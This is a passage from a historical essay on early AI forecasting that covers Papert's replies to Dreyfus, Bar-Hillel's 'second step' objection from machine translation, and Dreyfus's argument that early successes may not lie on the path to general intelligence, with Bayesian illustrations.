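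Part of Papert's reply undermines Ashby's account more than Dreyfus had. According to Papert, the story began with a proof Minsky did on paper at the 1956 summer meeting on AI at Dartmouth College. The proof surprised and pleased everyone there. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a program generated a new proof" and then "a computer invented an elegant new proof." Gelernter used Minsky's heuristics in his machine, but Papert says Gelernter never mentioned this theorem.

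If Papert is right, the geometry machine's most famous proof may not have come from the machine. A program following the same rules could well have found it, but the trapezoid problem, which Papert also cites, is better evidence of what Gelernter's program did. Answering Ashby's general question required a new result produced by a machine. The famous proof wasn't new, so it wouldn't answer that question even if the machine had found it.

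Papert defended another outsider, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said in 1959 that chess machines could match the textbook moves of a master game up to some point in the middle game. Papert objected that Dreyfus had left out Wiener's next sentence, which warned that when the machines went wrong they would "go very wrong and commit absurdities." He added that Wiener had been contrasting chess with checkers, in which programs supposedly already played better than a master until the endgame. Papert did not question this bigger exaggeration about checkers, though Samuel's own paper from the same year made no such claim.

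### The cautious readings

Several of these researchers were also cautious about what the programs showed. Samuel warned that he had run too few games to be sure his learning method was stable. Bobrow wrote that a program able to understand all of English, or even a large part of it, was still far off, though he thought STUDENT had shown that machines could understand within a narrow field.

Minsky gave the most specific warning in 1961, several years before his editorial. He wrote that a program can solve the simplest problems by applying every available operation to every situation that comes up. Harder problems have more possibilities and each attempt takes more effort, so a program can no longer simply fail and move on to the next idea. It must be selective enough to attempt nothing "without a compelling reason."

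He thought this showed the need for programs that plan, but he saw a problem with planning methods too. They relied on fixed sets of categories that were adequate for simple problems, and he thought they would be in danger of failing when harder problems required a descriptive language instead. In geometry, for example, a planner might need only a few categories, such as "equal sides" and "parallel lines," but a planner for everyday problems would have to describe situations that nobody had listed in advance.

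This directly challenges the continuum assumption because it gives a reason why methods that work on easy problems might fail on hard ones. Evans's program, ANALOGY, was a partial answer because it built descriptions out of relations such as "inside" and "above." But Evans had chosen the relations to suit the puzzles, so the program did not address the harder part of Minsky's problem.

In December 1962, Newell reviewed the difficulties of organizing the Logic Theorist, the chess program and a newer program called the General Problem Solver. He acknowledged that most of these difficulties were unsolved to some extent.

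In 1974, the view at Stanford's AI laboratory was that nobody could say how far off human-level programs were. Researchers would almost certainly need conceptual breakthroughs before they could estimate what programs they had to write, and faster computers alone would not bring large advances. This view is compatible with optimism about the eventual outcome, but hard to reconcile with a ten-year deadline.

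### The best case for the optimists

The optimists had a good answer to people who said that machines could not do such things at all, because a single working program refutes that claim. They also had a general argument from computer science, which holds that a digital computer can, at least in principle, carry out any process that somebody can state as precise rules for handling symbols. It was still uncertain whether people could find the rules for thinking, but they had now found rules that worked for several tasks that seemed to require it.

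How far these successes should have raised anyone's expectations depends on how surprising they were. Suppose an observer in 1955 gave symbolic AI a 20% chance of reaching general intelligence within 20 years. The observer thought early successes like these had a 90% chance of happening if it was going to get there, and a 60% chance if it was not, because researchers would pick tasks that suited their machines. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after seeing the successes should be:

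(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

An increase from 20% to 27% is small. An optimist could answer that 60% is much too high a probability for the programs succeeding even if general intelligence was a long way off, since most people had not expected a geometry machine to exist by 1960. With 20% in place of 60%, the estimate rises to 53%. The disagreement is then about that probability. Wang's result supports a higher figure, because it showed that at least one of the tasks was easier for a machine than it looked.

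Papert added that even if the failures showed that the tasks were beyond the computers of the time, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. He accused Dreyfus of drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade.

The programs' shared methods were the best evidence for generality. The Logic Theorist and the geometry machine both worked backward from a goal and broke it into subgoals. In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon began to separate such methods from any particular subject, which led to the General Problem Solver. It compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference, and searched for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not apply the operation yet, making that possible became the next goal.

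In one run, the program had to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not-(not-Q and P)." It noticed that R did not appear in the target and tried to get rid of it:

1. It kept only the first half, "R implies not-P." Now Q was missing, so it gave up on this path.
2. It kept only the second half, "not-R implies Q." Now P was missing, so it gave up again.
3. It went back to the full expression and looked for a rule that would apply to both halves together. The rule required "or" where the expression had "implies," so changing that became a new goal.

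This strategy is not specific to logic. The program also solved the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating the missionaries. Newell and Simon compared a record of the program's steps with those of a person working on the same problem, and the two matched to some extent. This was the right kind of evidence for a claim about human thought, and in 1961 they described it as fragmentary and encouraging.

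The General Problem Solver supported the optimists better than any of the five programs did, because one method worked on different kinds of problems. But people still had to supply the objects, differences and operations for each new kind of problem. The program took up much of the computer's memory, and the data it created while solving a problem soon filled the rest, so it could handle only modest problems. When Newell and his colleague George Ernst retired it in 1967, they wrote that larger memories would help, but that "conceptual difficulties would remain."

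## Bar-Hillel's objection: the second step is larger than the first

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to work on machine translation. After a few years of quick results, many researchers in that field believed a working system was close. He came to think that they had read too much into those results, and that AI researchers were making the same mistake.

### The early success of machine translation

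Bar-Hillel organized the first conference on machine translation (MT), at MIT in June 1952. He thought he was probably the only person at the time spending more than half his working hours on the subject. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. Annual spending had grown from about $10,000 to $3 million. He knew the field from theory and from visits to research groups, but said he "never wrote a program for MT" (quoted in Hutchins, 2006).

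Much of the public attention came from a demonstration in January 1954, when a computer translated some Russian sentences into English. Researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had given it a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel wrote that the demonstration proved nothing to the small group of experts but made machine translation a matter of international prestige. Soviet researchers joined the field immediately afterward.

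The experts already had better evidence, because by 1952 they had simulated a simple program by hand, looking up each Russian word and writing down its possible English equivalents. A reader who knew the scientific subject could usually make good sense of the result with enough time and effort.

Bar-Hillel thought this progress had created an illusion that a working system was close. The problems researchers had solved were "many but just the simplest ones," and the few that remained were very hard. We would expect this if people start with the problems they know how to solve. How quickly they solve those is then a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

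He illustrated the point with arithmetic. Suppose a Russian sentence has 20 words, and a dictionary gives two English equivalents per word on average, though seven or eight words have only one. Choosing one equivalent for every word gives a few tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles all but four of the words, and those four have three possible equivalents each, only 3⁴, or 81, combinations remain.

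If there were 30,000 combinations at the start, the program has eliminated 99.7% of them and seems nearly finished, even though its methods could not settle four of the original 12 or 13 ambiguous words, about a third. Bar-Hillel thought existing methods did worse, leaving at least five or six.

Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy," a name he credited to the researchers William Bull, Charles Africa and Daniel Teichroew. The fallacy is to expect the last 20% of a job to take a quarter of the effort already spent on the first 80%. Bar-Hillel expected it to take many times that effort, and he thought a few percent would remain out of reach forever.

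### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is about one of these remaining problems. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a short story about a boy, Little John, who is looking for his toy box. He finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." The argument runs as follows:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French has to choose between *plume* and *parc*.
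2. Grammar does not settle the choice, because "pen" is a noun in both senses.
3. A reader settles it by knowing the usual sizes of things. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.
4. No existing dictionary or translation program gave a computer this knowledge.
5. The computer could therefore get the sentence right only through a rule made up for the occasion, which would fail on the next example.

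The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that enough of the words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this worked for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to the text, but argued that more words would not help a computer without that knowledge.

Later in the same paper, Bar-Hillel gave a better example of this than the story about Little John. In "The pen was in the inkstand," the pen is for writing, but in "The inkstand was in the pen," it must be an enclosure. Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checked for related words nearby would choose *plume* both times. In the Little John story, a program could pick the playpen by counting which words tend to appear together, because "little" and "toy" suggest children.

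Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. His argument only required that they occur sometimes, because a system would then need a human editor to match the quality of a human translator, and so would not be fully automatic.

His colleagues usually reacted first by asking why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical." He argued that people know infinitely many facts. For example, someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

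This is the weakest part of the argument. Bar-Hillel himself pointed out that people don't store all those facts either. They work them out when they need them, so the example shows that a translation machine would have to draw inferences, not that it would need an infinite memory. He accepted that a machine might one day draw such inferences, and objected only that nobody had made a serious proposal for getting it to do so when a person would.

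### The quarrel with McCarthy

At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, the computer scientist John McCarthy described a planned program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a formal language and reason from them. Bar-Hillel heard the proposal and did not take it seriously. McCarthy's published paper, *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), includes their debate.

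In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. From facts such as "the car is at home" and a rule about when driving is possible, the program was meant to conclude that he should walk to his car. Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas." He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, what time the man had to be there, and how the program would pick out the relevant facts from the millions it would need. He complained of a "cavalier way of jumping over orders of magnitude" and doubted that McCarthy had taken even the first step toward closing the gap.

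McCarthy agreed that the model was too simple for practical problems. But he thought the conceptual difficulties already arose in a model this simple, and that once researchers had solved them, they could easily make the model more complex.

McCarthy was in effect predicting that the first step would be the hard one. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in finding a few ideas, since researchers only have to find them once. Bar-Hillel's view makes more sense if every new situation brings details that earlier ones did not prepare the program for. The debate did not settle which kind of difficulty common sense involves, though the then-recent history of machine translation supported Bar-Hillel.

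In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel applied the same reasoning to programs that learned. He warned that it would be "disastrous to extrapolate" from checkers programs and perceptrons to translation. Samuel's checkers program did not have to discover the rules of the game, but some researchers hoped a translation program would discover the rules of grammar by itself.

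### The size objection

Bar-Hillel stated the general objection in "Critique of June 1966 Meeting," published in the newsletter of SIGART, a group of AI researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery. Dreyfus quotes the passage in his 1972 book. Bar-Hillel said that many people, particularly in AI, get a computer to do something new and then believe the remaining steps are "nothing more than an exercise in technical ability." They assume that if a computer can do a thing at all, it can also do it well. In his view, the step from not doing something to doing it a little is "very much smaller than the next step," to doing it well.

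Bar-Hillel objected that getting a system from poor performance to good usually takes much more effort than getting it from nothing to poor performance. The people he criticized had seen the first step and assumed that the second would take about as much effort or less. If the first step took three years, they would expect a good system within another three. But if the second step takes 20 times as much effort and the pace of work stays the same, it will take 60 years.

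The objection is about how difficult the second step is. It does not imply that the step is impossible or that the first step went in the wrong direction. Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel "too generous" for leaving out this last possibility.

The objection also has exceptions. Hao Wang needed less than two years to improve on the Logic Theorist's partial success, because there turned out to be a much better method for the task. The objection is therefore a good reason not to assume the next step will be small, but it doesn't establish how large that step will be for a particular task.

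The origin of the name "first-step fallacy" is less clear than that of the idea. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that Bar-Hillel "has called" it the "fallacy of the successful first step," but his endnote to that sentence cites only Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, as an example of the fallacy. The SIGART passage he quotes later in the book mentions "fallacious thinking" but does not include the name, which is also absent from Bar-Hillel's "pen" paper and his 1962 article on the future of machine translation. Bar-Hillel may have used the longer name in a talk, but the shorter "first-step fallacy," which appears several times in Dreyfus's book, could be Dreyfus's own.

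### The game against Greenblatt's program

Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts, without giving references, that Bar-Hillel was due to speak about fallacies in AI at a symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics in October 1967. He planned to use chess as an example, arguing that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well will not necessarily play well for the rest of the game.

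The day before Bar-Hillel's talk, Seymour Papert described a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT that played, he said, like a talented player with at least two years' experience. Papert said it played this well because Greenblatt had "tamed" the computer rather than letting it learn from its mistakes. Bar-Hillel added to his own talk that he seemed to have been wrong about chess. He said he was sorry to have blundered but glad a computer had done better than he expected.

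Bar-Hillel later went to MIT and played the program himself. It answered his first moves within a second or so, always with a standard reply. On his tenth turn, he deliberately played a move that an expert would not have recommended. The program took about a minute and a half to reply and made such a bad mistake that he was clearly going to win.

The program, MacHack VI, had an opening book, a stored collection of standard first moves and replies. While the game followed the book, the program could look up its moves, so they reflected the knowledge of the people who compiled the book. The tenth move was the first real test of how the program chose a move itself.

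This was the kind of outside test that the five programs lacked. But it was a single game, played by a critic who was looking for weaknesses, so it is poor evidence of overall strength.

The program's tournament results are more useful. In 1967 it won 3 games, lost 12 and drew 3, according to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com. It also checkmated Dreyfus. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* reports that Greenblatt had added fifty heuristics from his own knowledge of chess, and that the program earned a 1400 rating that year, the level of a good high school player.

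Papert's description was therefore roughly accurate, and the program could do more than repeat moves from its opening book. Bar-Hillel was still right that standard opening moves are weak evidence about the rest of a game. He also rejected Papert's explanation of the program's success. He thought Greenblatt had learned to write better programs from the machine's failures.

### The verdict on machine translation in the 1960s

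By the time of the symposium, machine translation had lost much of its official support in the United States. ALPAC, a government advisory committee, had studied the field for two years and reported in November 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Titus (1967) reports that the committee recommended withdrawing government support in favor of more theoretical work, such as computational linguistics, and that bitter debate followed.

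Bar-Hillel had explained in 1962 how a translation that was quick to produce could still waste time. Suppose 100 scientists want to read a page of Russian. A human translator needs about two hours to produce a version that takes each of them six minutes to read. A machine needs about a minute, but its version takes twelve minutes to read. The machine saves the translator about two hours, but the readers spend a combined ten hours more on the page. With these figures, using the machine saves time overall only if fewer than 20 people read the page.

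The second step mattered so much in translation partly because the machine's output, though already readable, was too poor to save much work.

Bar-Hillel returned to the subject in 1971 in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*. He wrote that the goal of matching a good human translator "has led to a dead end," and that researchers were roughly back where they had started 19 years earlier. He recommended studying human-machine partnerships and lower-quality automatic translation.

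He also admitted that he had used "high quality" much too absolutely. A translation might be good enough for one reader and useless to another, or good enough only if the reader could ask the computer questions about it. The distance from "poor" to "good" in the size objection therefore depends on the reader and the purpose. Getting the gist of an article requires a much smaller second step than publishing a translation of it.

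### What he got right and wrong

Macklovitch's *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996) distinguishes two readings of the "pen" argument. The narrow reading is that a system of the time could not match human translators unless someone edited its output, because some sentences required knowledge it did not have. The broad reading is that no computer ever could. Macklovitch accepted the narrow reading and thought events had largely supported the broad one too. He doubted that machine translation had even 5% of the world market, and programs that could draw inferences about the world worked only in very limited settings.

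The broad reading has turned out to be false. In 2026, leading language models translate the story about Little John correctly and can explain that a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. The story is a poor test because the models' training text includes discussions of it, but they also handle new sentences that depend on the same kind of knowledge. Many people use automatic translation every day with no human editor, though translators still check work where mistakes would have serious consequences.

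Bar-Hillel was right that the second step was larger than the first. The Georgetown demonstration came less than five years after Weaver's 1949 memorandum, but it took more than 60 years after that to produce automatic translations of ordinary text that many readers accept without editing. An estimate of the second period based on the first would have been decades too short.

Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen." His argument showed that translation requires knowledge of the world, and that nobody knew how to give a computer enough of it. That was good evidence against a working system in the near future, but he called it almost a full demonstration that the goal was unattainable "altogether." He made the opposite mistake from the one he criticized, because he treated a present failure as evidence of a permanent one.

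Researchers trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, and the networks picked up much of the necessary knowledge from it, without anyone writing a universal encyclopedia by hand. Bar-Hillel had considered machine learning and rejected it, calling translation by learning machines "still-born" in his 1962 lectures. He argued that children master grammar after hearing and speaking a few hundred thousand sentences because evolution has prepared their brains for it, and that computers have no such preparation. He may well have been right that a computer could not learn a language from so few examples, but today's models train on trillions of words.

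## Dreyfus's objection: an early success may not lie on the path

Bar-Hillel thought that AI researchers badly underestimated the size of the second step, but he accepted that they had taken a first one. Dreyfus did not accept even this. In his view, a success counts as a step toward a goal only if there is reason to think that more steps of the same kind could reach it. If Dreyfus was right, more work on programs like the Logic Theorist might never produce general intelligence.

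Dreyfus made versions of this argument from 1965 to 2012, and they became more sweeping over time. The modest version, that an early success may not lie on the path to general intelligence, is hard to dispute, but the sweeping ones need their own evidence, which was much harder to find.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In *Computers and Thought*, Feigenbaum and Feldman claimed that AI was making tangible progress, and they defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal." Dreyfus replied in 1965 that under this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward a flight to the moon.

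The definition allows this. When the moon is overhead, a man 20 meters up a tree has covered about one 19-millionth of the distance, and he could report steady improvement by climbing taller trees. But no tree reaches the moon, and climbing doesn't teach anyone to build a rocket. We can't tell from the man's height whether his method can cover the rest of the distance, which is what matters.

Dreyfus had in mind a program that answered questions about baseball, which the same anthology presented as an important initial step toward discovering how understanding works. The program accepted only a very restricted vocabulary and grammar.

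Dreyfus saw the same pattern across the field, an early, dramatic success followed by smaller gains and disappointment. He suggested that progress might get harder and harder, as accelerating an object does when it approaches the speed of light. Or researchers might be facing a discontinuity, like the man who climbs a tree to reach the moon.

Both explanations predict quick gains followed by slow ones, so it is hard to choose between them from a record of results. The size objection, that researchers would eventually succeed with enough work, predicts the same pattern. The pattern was also less uniform than Dreyfus suggested. By his own account, pattern recognition had never had a simple early success, and Samuel was still improving his checkers player. To show that researchers' methods could not lead to general intelligence, Dreyfus had to explain what those methods lacked.

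### What people seem to do differently

Dreyfus argued that people handle information in ways that digital computers cannot, using three basic abilities: fringe consciousness, insight and tolerance of ambiguity. He thought the early tasks had not required these abilities, but that harder ones would.

Fringe consciousness is awareness of things outside the focus of attention, such as a ticking clock that we notice only when it stops. Dreyfus's main example was a chess player whose spoken thoughts Simon had quoted. The player noticed that an opposing rook had no defender. He then worked out that he could push a pawn and, if the bishop retreated, give check with the queen and pick up the rook. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. But he thought that the player could not have found the rook by examining the pieces one by one, and that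 cues from all over the board must have drawn his attention to it.

Dreyfus reasonably asked why, if the player had been searching unconsciously and doing it well, he switched to a slow, conscious search once he had spotted the rook. Perhaps people use a fast, rough method to find promising moves and a slower one to check them. In any case, a computer could easily find the rook by examining the pieces one by one, since the opponent has at most 16.

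Dreyfus used "insight" to mean the ability to tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon devised a planning program for logic problems, with 12 operations for rewriting formulas. They classed eight as essential, such as reducing "P or P" to P, and four as inessential, such as changing "P or Q" to "Q or P." The program ignored the inessential differences, solved the simplified problem, and used the solution as a plan for the original one. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had sorted the operations themselves before the program began.

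Dreyfus was right that the sorting was an important part of the structure the researchers supplied. But it doesn't follow that no program could do it. The researchers' rule was that essential operations make large changes to a formula's appearance, and a program could try to measure those changes.

Because people can tolerate ambiguity, they can make a meaning only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" might mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd, but "stand one mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Neither listener needs an exact distance. Dreyfus thought a digital computer, which works on definite data, could not leave a meaning partly open.

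These examples gave good reason to doubt that the early programs worked the way people do, but weaker reason to expect a limit on what machines could do, because a machine might get the same results by other means. Partway through the paper, Dreyfus acknowledged that nothing he had said so far suggested computers could not process the same information in their own way.

### How people see ANALOGY's figures

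In his 1972 book, Dreyfus quoted a fuller example from the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim, who described how a person might approach one of the puzzles that ANALOGY solved. The person would see that figure A has a large, complicated shape above a smaller, simpler one, but would hardly notice exact lengths. A and B side by side would look confusing at first. Then the four smaller shapes would suddenly form a rectangle, with two circles above two squares, and the two large circles would appear as an addition to it. When the person turned to C, one possible answer would look too similar to it, another would not look similar enough, and the right one would be obvious.

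Many people who have solved such puzzles will recognize the moment when the figures fall into place. But Arnheim's description was no better tested than Evans's guess that most people would explain their reasoning much as ANALOGY worked. It also exaggerated the contrast with ANALOGY, which looked for its answer using relations such as "inside" and "above," not exact coordinates.

Dreyfus used Arnheim's account to challenge Minsky, who felt sure that any reasoning by analogy involved rules of the same general kind as ANALOGY's. If Minsky was right, researchers could hope to improve the program until it matched people. Dreyfus objected that this reasoning was circular. He argued that Minsky and Evans based their optimism on a hypothesis about human thought that had little to support it except that it would justify their optimism.

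This is the strongest form of the direction objection. Dreyfus was asking why we should think ANALOGY was a step toward analogical reasoning in general, and that is a good question even if Arnheim was wrong about how people see.

### Four areas and a nearby boundary

Dreyfus thought researchers expected too much from their early successes because they treated intelligence as a single continuum. He instead divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each. The table lists the areas in the order used in his 1972 book.

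| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic, where meaning and context do not matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables, translating word by word with a dictionary | Good |
| Simple formal, with explicit rules and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, proofs by a mechanical procedure | Good |
| Complex formal, with explicit rules but too many possibilities | Chess, Go, proofs with no mechanical procedure | Limited |
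| Nonformal, where meaning depends on the situation | Everyday language, riddles, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | None |

In 1965 Dreyfus placed the nonformal area second. He later moved it to the end, but warned that even this order was too encouraging because it made everyday activity look like a more complicated kind of formal problem. He considered everyday activity more basic than the formal areas, in the way that people learn to talk before they learn mathematics.

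The division fits much of the early record. The Logic Theorist and the checkers player succeeded in the simple formal area. STUDENT accepted English, which belongs to the nonformal area, but Bobrow's choice of algebra problems let the program treat the text as a set of equations. On this view, the Logic Theorist's proofs provide little evidence about how a machine could understand English prose, which was one of the aims Newell, Shaw and Simon had listed for it.

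The weak point is the line Dreyfus drew between simple and complex formal activities. He conceded that the difference "need not be absolute." It was one of degree, but he thought the combinatorial explosion made it a difference in kind in practice. What a computer can do in practice depends on its speed, memory and search method, so a game could move from the complex area to the simple one without the game itself changing. Dreyfus also seems to have drawn the line partly according to what programs had already done. He classed checkers as simple and chess as complex when he knew of a good checkers program but no good chess program.

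He concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. In the other areas, he thought they would be most useful as partners for people. For example, a chess player could find the interesting part of the board and have a machine work through the moves. In 1972 he cited a success of this kind, a theorem prover called SAM that had solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. A mathematician chose its starting formulas and could stop it to add new ones or delete unproductive ones.

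### Alchemy and the missing proof of an obstacle

The optimists could answer claims about limits with Feigenbaum and Feldman's point that nobody had proved an insurmountable obstacle existed. Armer added that even if there was a limit, no evidence showed that machines were already close to it.

Dreyfus answered with a comparison to alchemy. The alchemists had learned to distill mercury from what seemed to be dirt, and after several hundred years of failing to turn lead into gold, they still refused to believe that their methods could not do it. Dreyfus imagined a fifteenth-century alchemist arguing, almost word for word as Feigenbaum and Feldman had, that nobody had shown any obstacle to finding the philosopher's stone, which could turn any element into any other. That claim would have been true, but the alchemist would still have been wrong to expect success.

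This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that AI was like alchemy. Papert preferred to compare AI with early aviation. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and engineers got much further by building on it. We can tell which of these early successes led somewhere because we know what happened next, but in 1965 nobody knew what the Logic Theorist would lead to.

Dreyfus pointed out that people eventually did get gold from lead, but only after they gave up alchemy and studied matter at a deeper level. His comparison of symbolic AI to alchemy therefore supports doubts about symbolic AI's methods, but not about whether a machine could ever be intelligent.

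### How the claim grew

The 1965 paper was cautious in places. Dreyfus wrote that only experiments could determine how far faster machines and better heuristics would get. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physical processes, but he thought this was hopeless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest ones would take far too long. Still, he ended by saying that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

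In 1972 Dreyfus stated that researchers cannot claim to have taken even an easy first step toward a goal unless they have reason to believe that more such steps could reach it. One of his examples was Bobrow's program STUDENT. Bobrow had expected further work on its theory of language to produce much more sophisticated systems, but Dreyfus reported that none had appeared since.

Minsky had seen great promise in STUDENT's ability to learn. After being told once that distance equals speed times time, it could solve a large new group of problems. Dreyfus replied that the program could not use this equation twice in the same problem, because it had no way to work out which quantities went together. A person who had understood the formula could do this easily.

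The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on people who call a program a step toward something. They should be able to explain why they think the remaining steps are possible. But Dreyfus also suggested that these programs might be "strides in the opposite direction," and for that he needed evidence that the work was leading away from intelligence. His evidence was that the programs were narrow and that five years had passed without the promised generalizations. We would expect the same if the direction was right and the next step was very large.

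By 2012 Dreyfus had gone further. He saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress toward AI, or that AI was even possible. He argued that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky, and that claims of incremental progress would make no sense if AI was impossible.

This claim covers every possible method, so the failures of a few kinds of program cannot establish it. It also fits poorly with his earlier writing. In 1965 he had argued that if the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, people should be able to build a device that works like it, and in 1972 he left open whether a sufficiently complex neural network could learn. Both are reasons to think that some form of AI might be possible, whatever the prospects for rule-based programs. People can also make progress toward a goal before they know it is possible, as mathematicians often do with a conjecture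 before anyone knows whether it is true.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert's 1968 memo, a draft written at MIT, was a long and angry reply to Dreyfus's early papers. Papert distinguished three claims that he thought Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit to what digital computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do.

Dreyfus argued for a limit partly with an example about betting on a horse race. A machine could consider each horse's age, jockey and past performance, but something else might decide the race. A horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. The machine could never finish examining every factor that could matter, but if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

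Papert replied that people leave things out too, and sometimes do worse than other people. This defeats the argument as Dreyfus stated it, because by the same standard people would be unintelligent too. But the reply does not explain how a program should pick out the facts that matter, the difficulty Bar-Hillel had raised with McCarthy.

Dreyfus also thought that a computer would get caught in a circle when it interpreted language. The meaning of each word depends on the context, and the context is made of other words, so the computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any of them. Papert compared this to a pair of equations:

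x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Solving the equations does not require knowing either unknown in advance. Adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert acknowledged that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs, but his example shows that circularity alone does not make it insoluble. He accused Dreyfus of declaring procedures impossible because Dreyfus could not think of any.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the short strokes at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would perceive them as equal. Papert reported that certain real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction. He explained that a program has to look at the space around a line to identify it, and what it finds there can affect the result.

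Papert then challenged the line Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers, "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves." Even with only five choices per move, there would be 5²⁰ paths, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined a million paths a second would need three years to choose one move. Samuel's program could look 20 moves ahead only in exceptional cases, such as long series of forced captures. Papert put the average number of choices at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. This makes chess much harder to search, but the difference is one of degree, and Dreyfus needed a reason to put the two games on opposite sides of a boundary.

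Whether AI research had stagnated depended on what counted as progress. Dreyfus had complained that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. According to Papert, the researchers chose a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and change, and they cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's article was in press. He also pointed out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of early papers. As a field matures, he argued, its researchers turn from complete machines to specialized problems, just as an expert on metals can improve airplanes without being able to build one. This is often true, but specialized work can pile up in a field that is getting no closer to its main goal, so it doesn't show whether AI had stagnated.

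Papert's best evidence against a nearby boundary was Greenblatt's chess program, which had beaten Dreyfus. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He later said the sentence described the field at the time and was not a prediction, which is a fair reading. But he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near.

This left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed within about two years. If it was not significant because it could not beat the world champion, then he was only denying that machines would match the best people, and they might still match people of ordinary ability.

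Papert thought that intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge, so an intelligent program would have to be very large. He saw money and skilled people as the main shortages. Each of the experiments Dreyfus had criticized took far less programming than a new programming language, so he thought it perverse to draw general conclusions from their failures. This is a reasonable defense, but if a program is too small for us to learn much about general intelligence from its failures, we probably can't learn much from its successes either.

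### How much a first success should count

Bayes' rule helps to show how far the direction objection goes. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the right path ÷ its probability on a wrong path)

The observer in 1955 thought early successes had a probability of 0.9 on the right path and 0.6 on a wrong one. Seeing them therefore multiplied the odds of being on the right path by 1.5, which raised the observer's estimate from 20% to about 27%. Successes of this kind are weak evidence that the path is right.

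The man in the tree would be just as likely to manage his climb whether or not trees led to the moon, so his climb should not change anyone's estimate of whether they do. The early programs were probably not quite like this. If computers had been unable to prove even simple theorems, most people would have taken that as evidence against symbolic AI. And if failure would have lowered their estimate of its prospects, success should have raised it at least a little.

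Several successes are stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. Five independent successes of this strength would raise the estimate from 20% to about 65%. But the five early programs used related methods, and their designers chose tasks that suited those methods. After the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove theorems in geometry was less surprising, whether or not symbolic AI was on the right path.

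The same calculation applies to slow progress. Suppose a slow decade is 60% likely on the right path and 90% likely on a wrong one. The estimate then falls from 27% back to 20%. Even if a slow decade were certain on a wrong path, the estimate would fall only to about 18%.

Dreyfus could argue that 0.6 is too high because researchers on the right path would rarely have such a bad decade. But if Bar-Hillel was right that the second step is much larger than the first, slow progress is common on the right path too. The stronger the size objection is, the weaker a slowdown is as evidence that researchers are on the wrong path.

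These probabilities are only illustrations, but they show why the direction objection is a much stronger reason to doubt a forecast of success than to conclude that the research will fail. A forecaster who relies on a first success has to explain why the same methods would work on the rest of the problem. A critic who predicts failure also has to give reasons why the methods would not work, beyond pointing to a few disappointing years.

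Seeing what happens to a method as researchers extend it would give better evidence of whether it leads toward general intelligence. Dreyfus raised this question about a program by Ross Quillian that stored word meanings as a network of linked facts. The program defined only 50 to 60 words. Minsky estimated that it held a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would require about a million.

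Dreyfus wanted to know whether the stored data grew in proportion to the number of definitions or exponentially. If it grew in proportion, a store several thousand times as large might be enough, and the main problem would be size. If it grew exponentially, no practical computer could hold the data, and researchers would need a different method. He could not find the answer in the published work.

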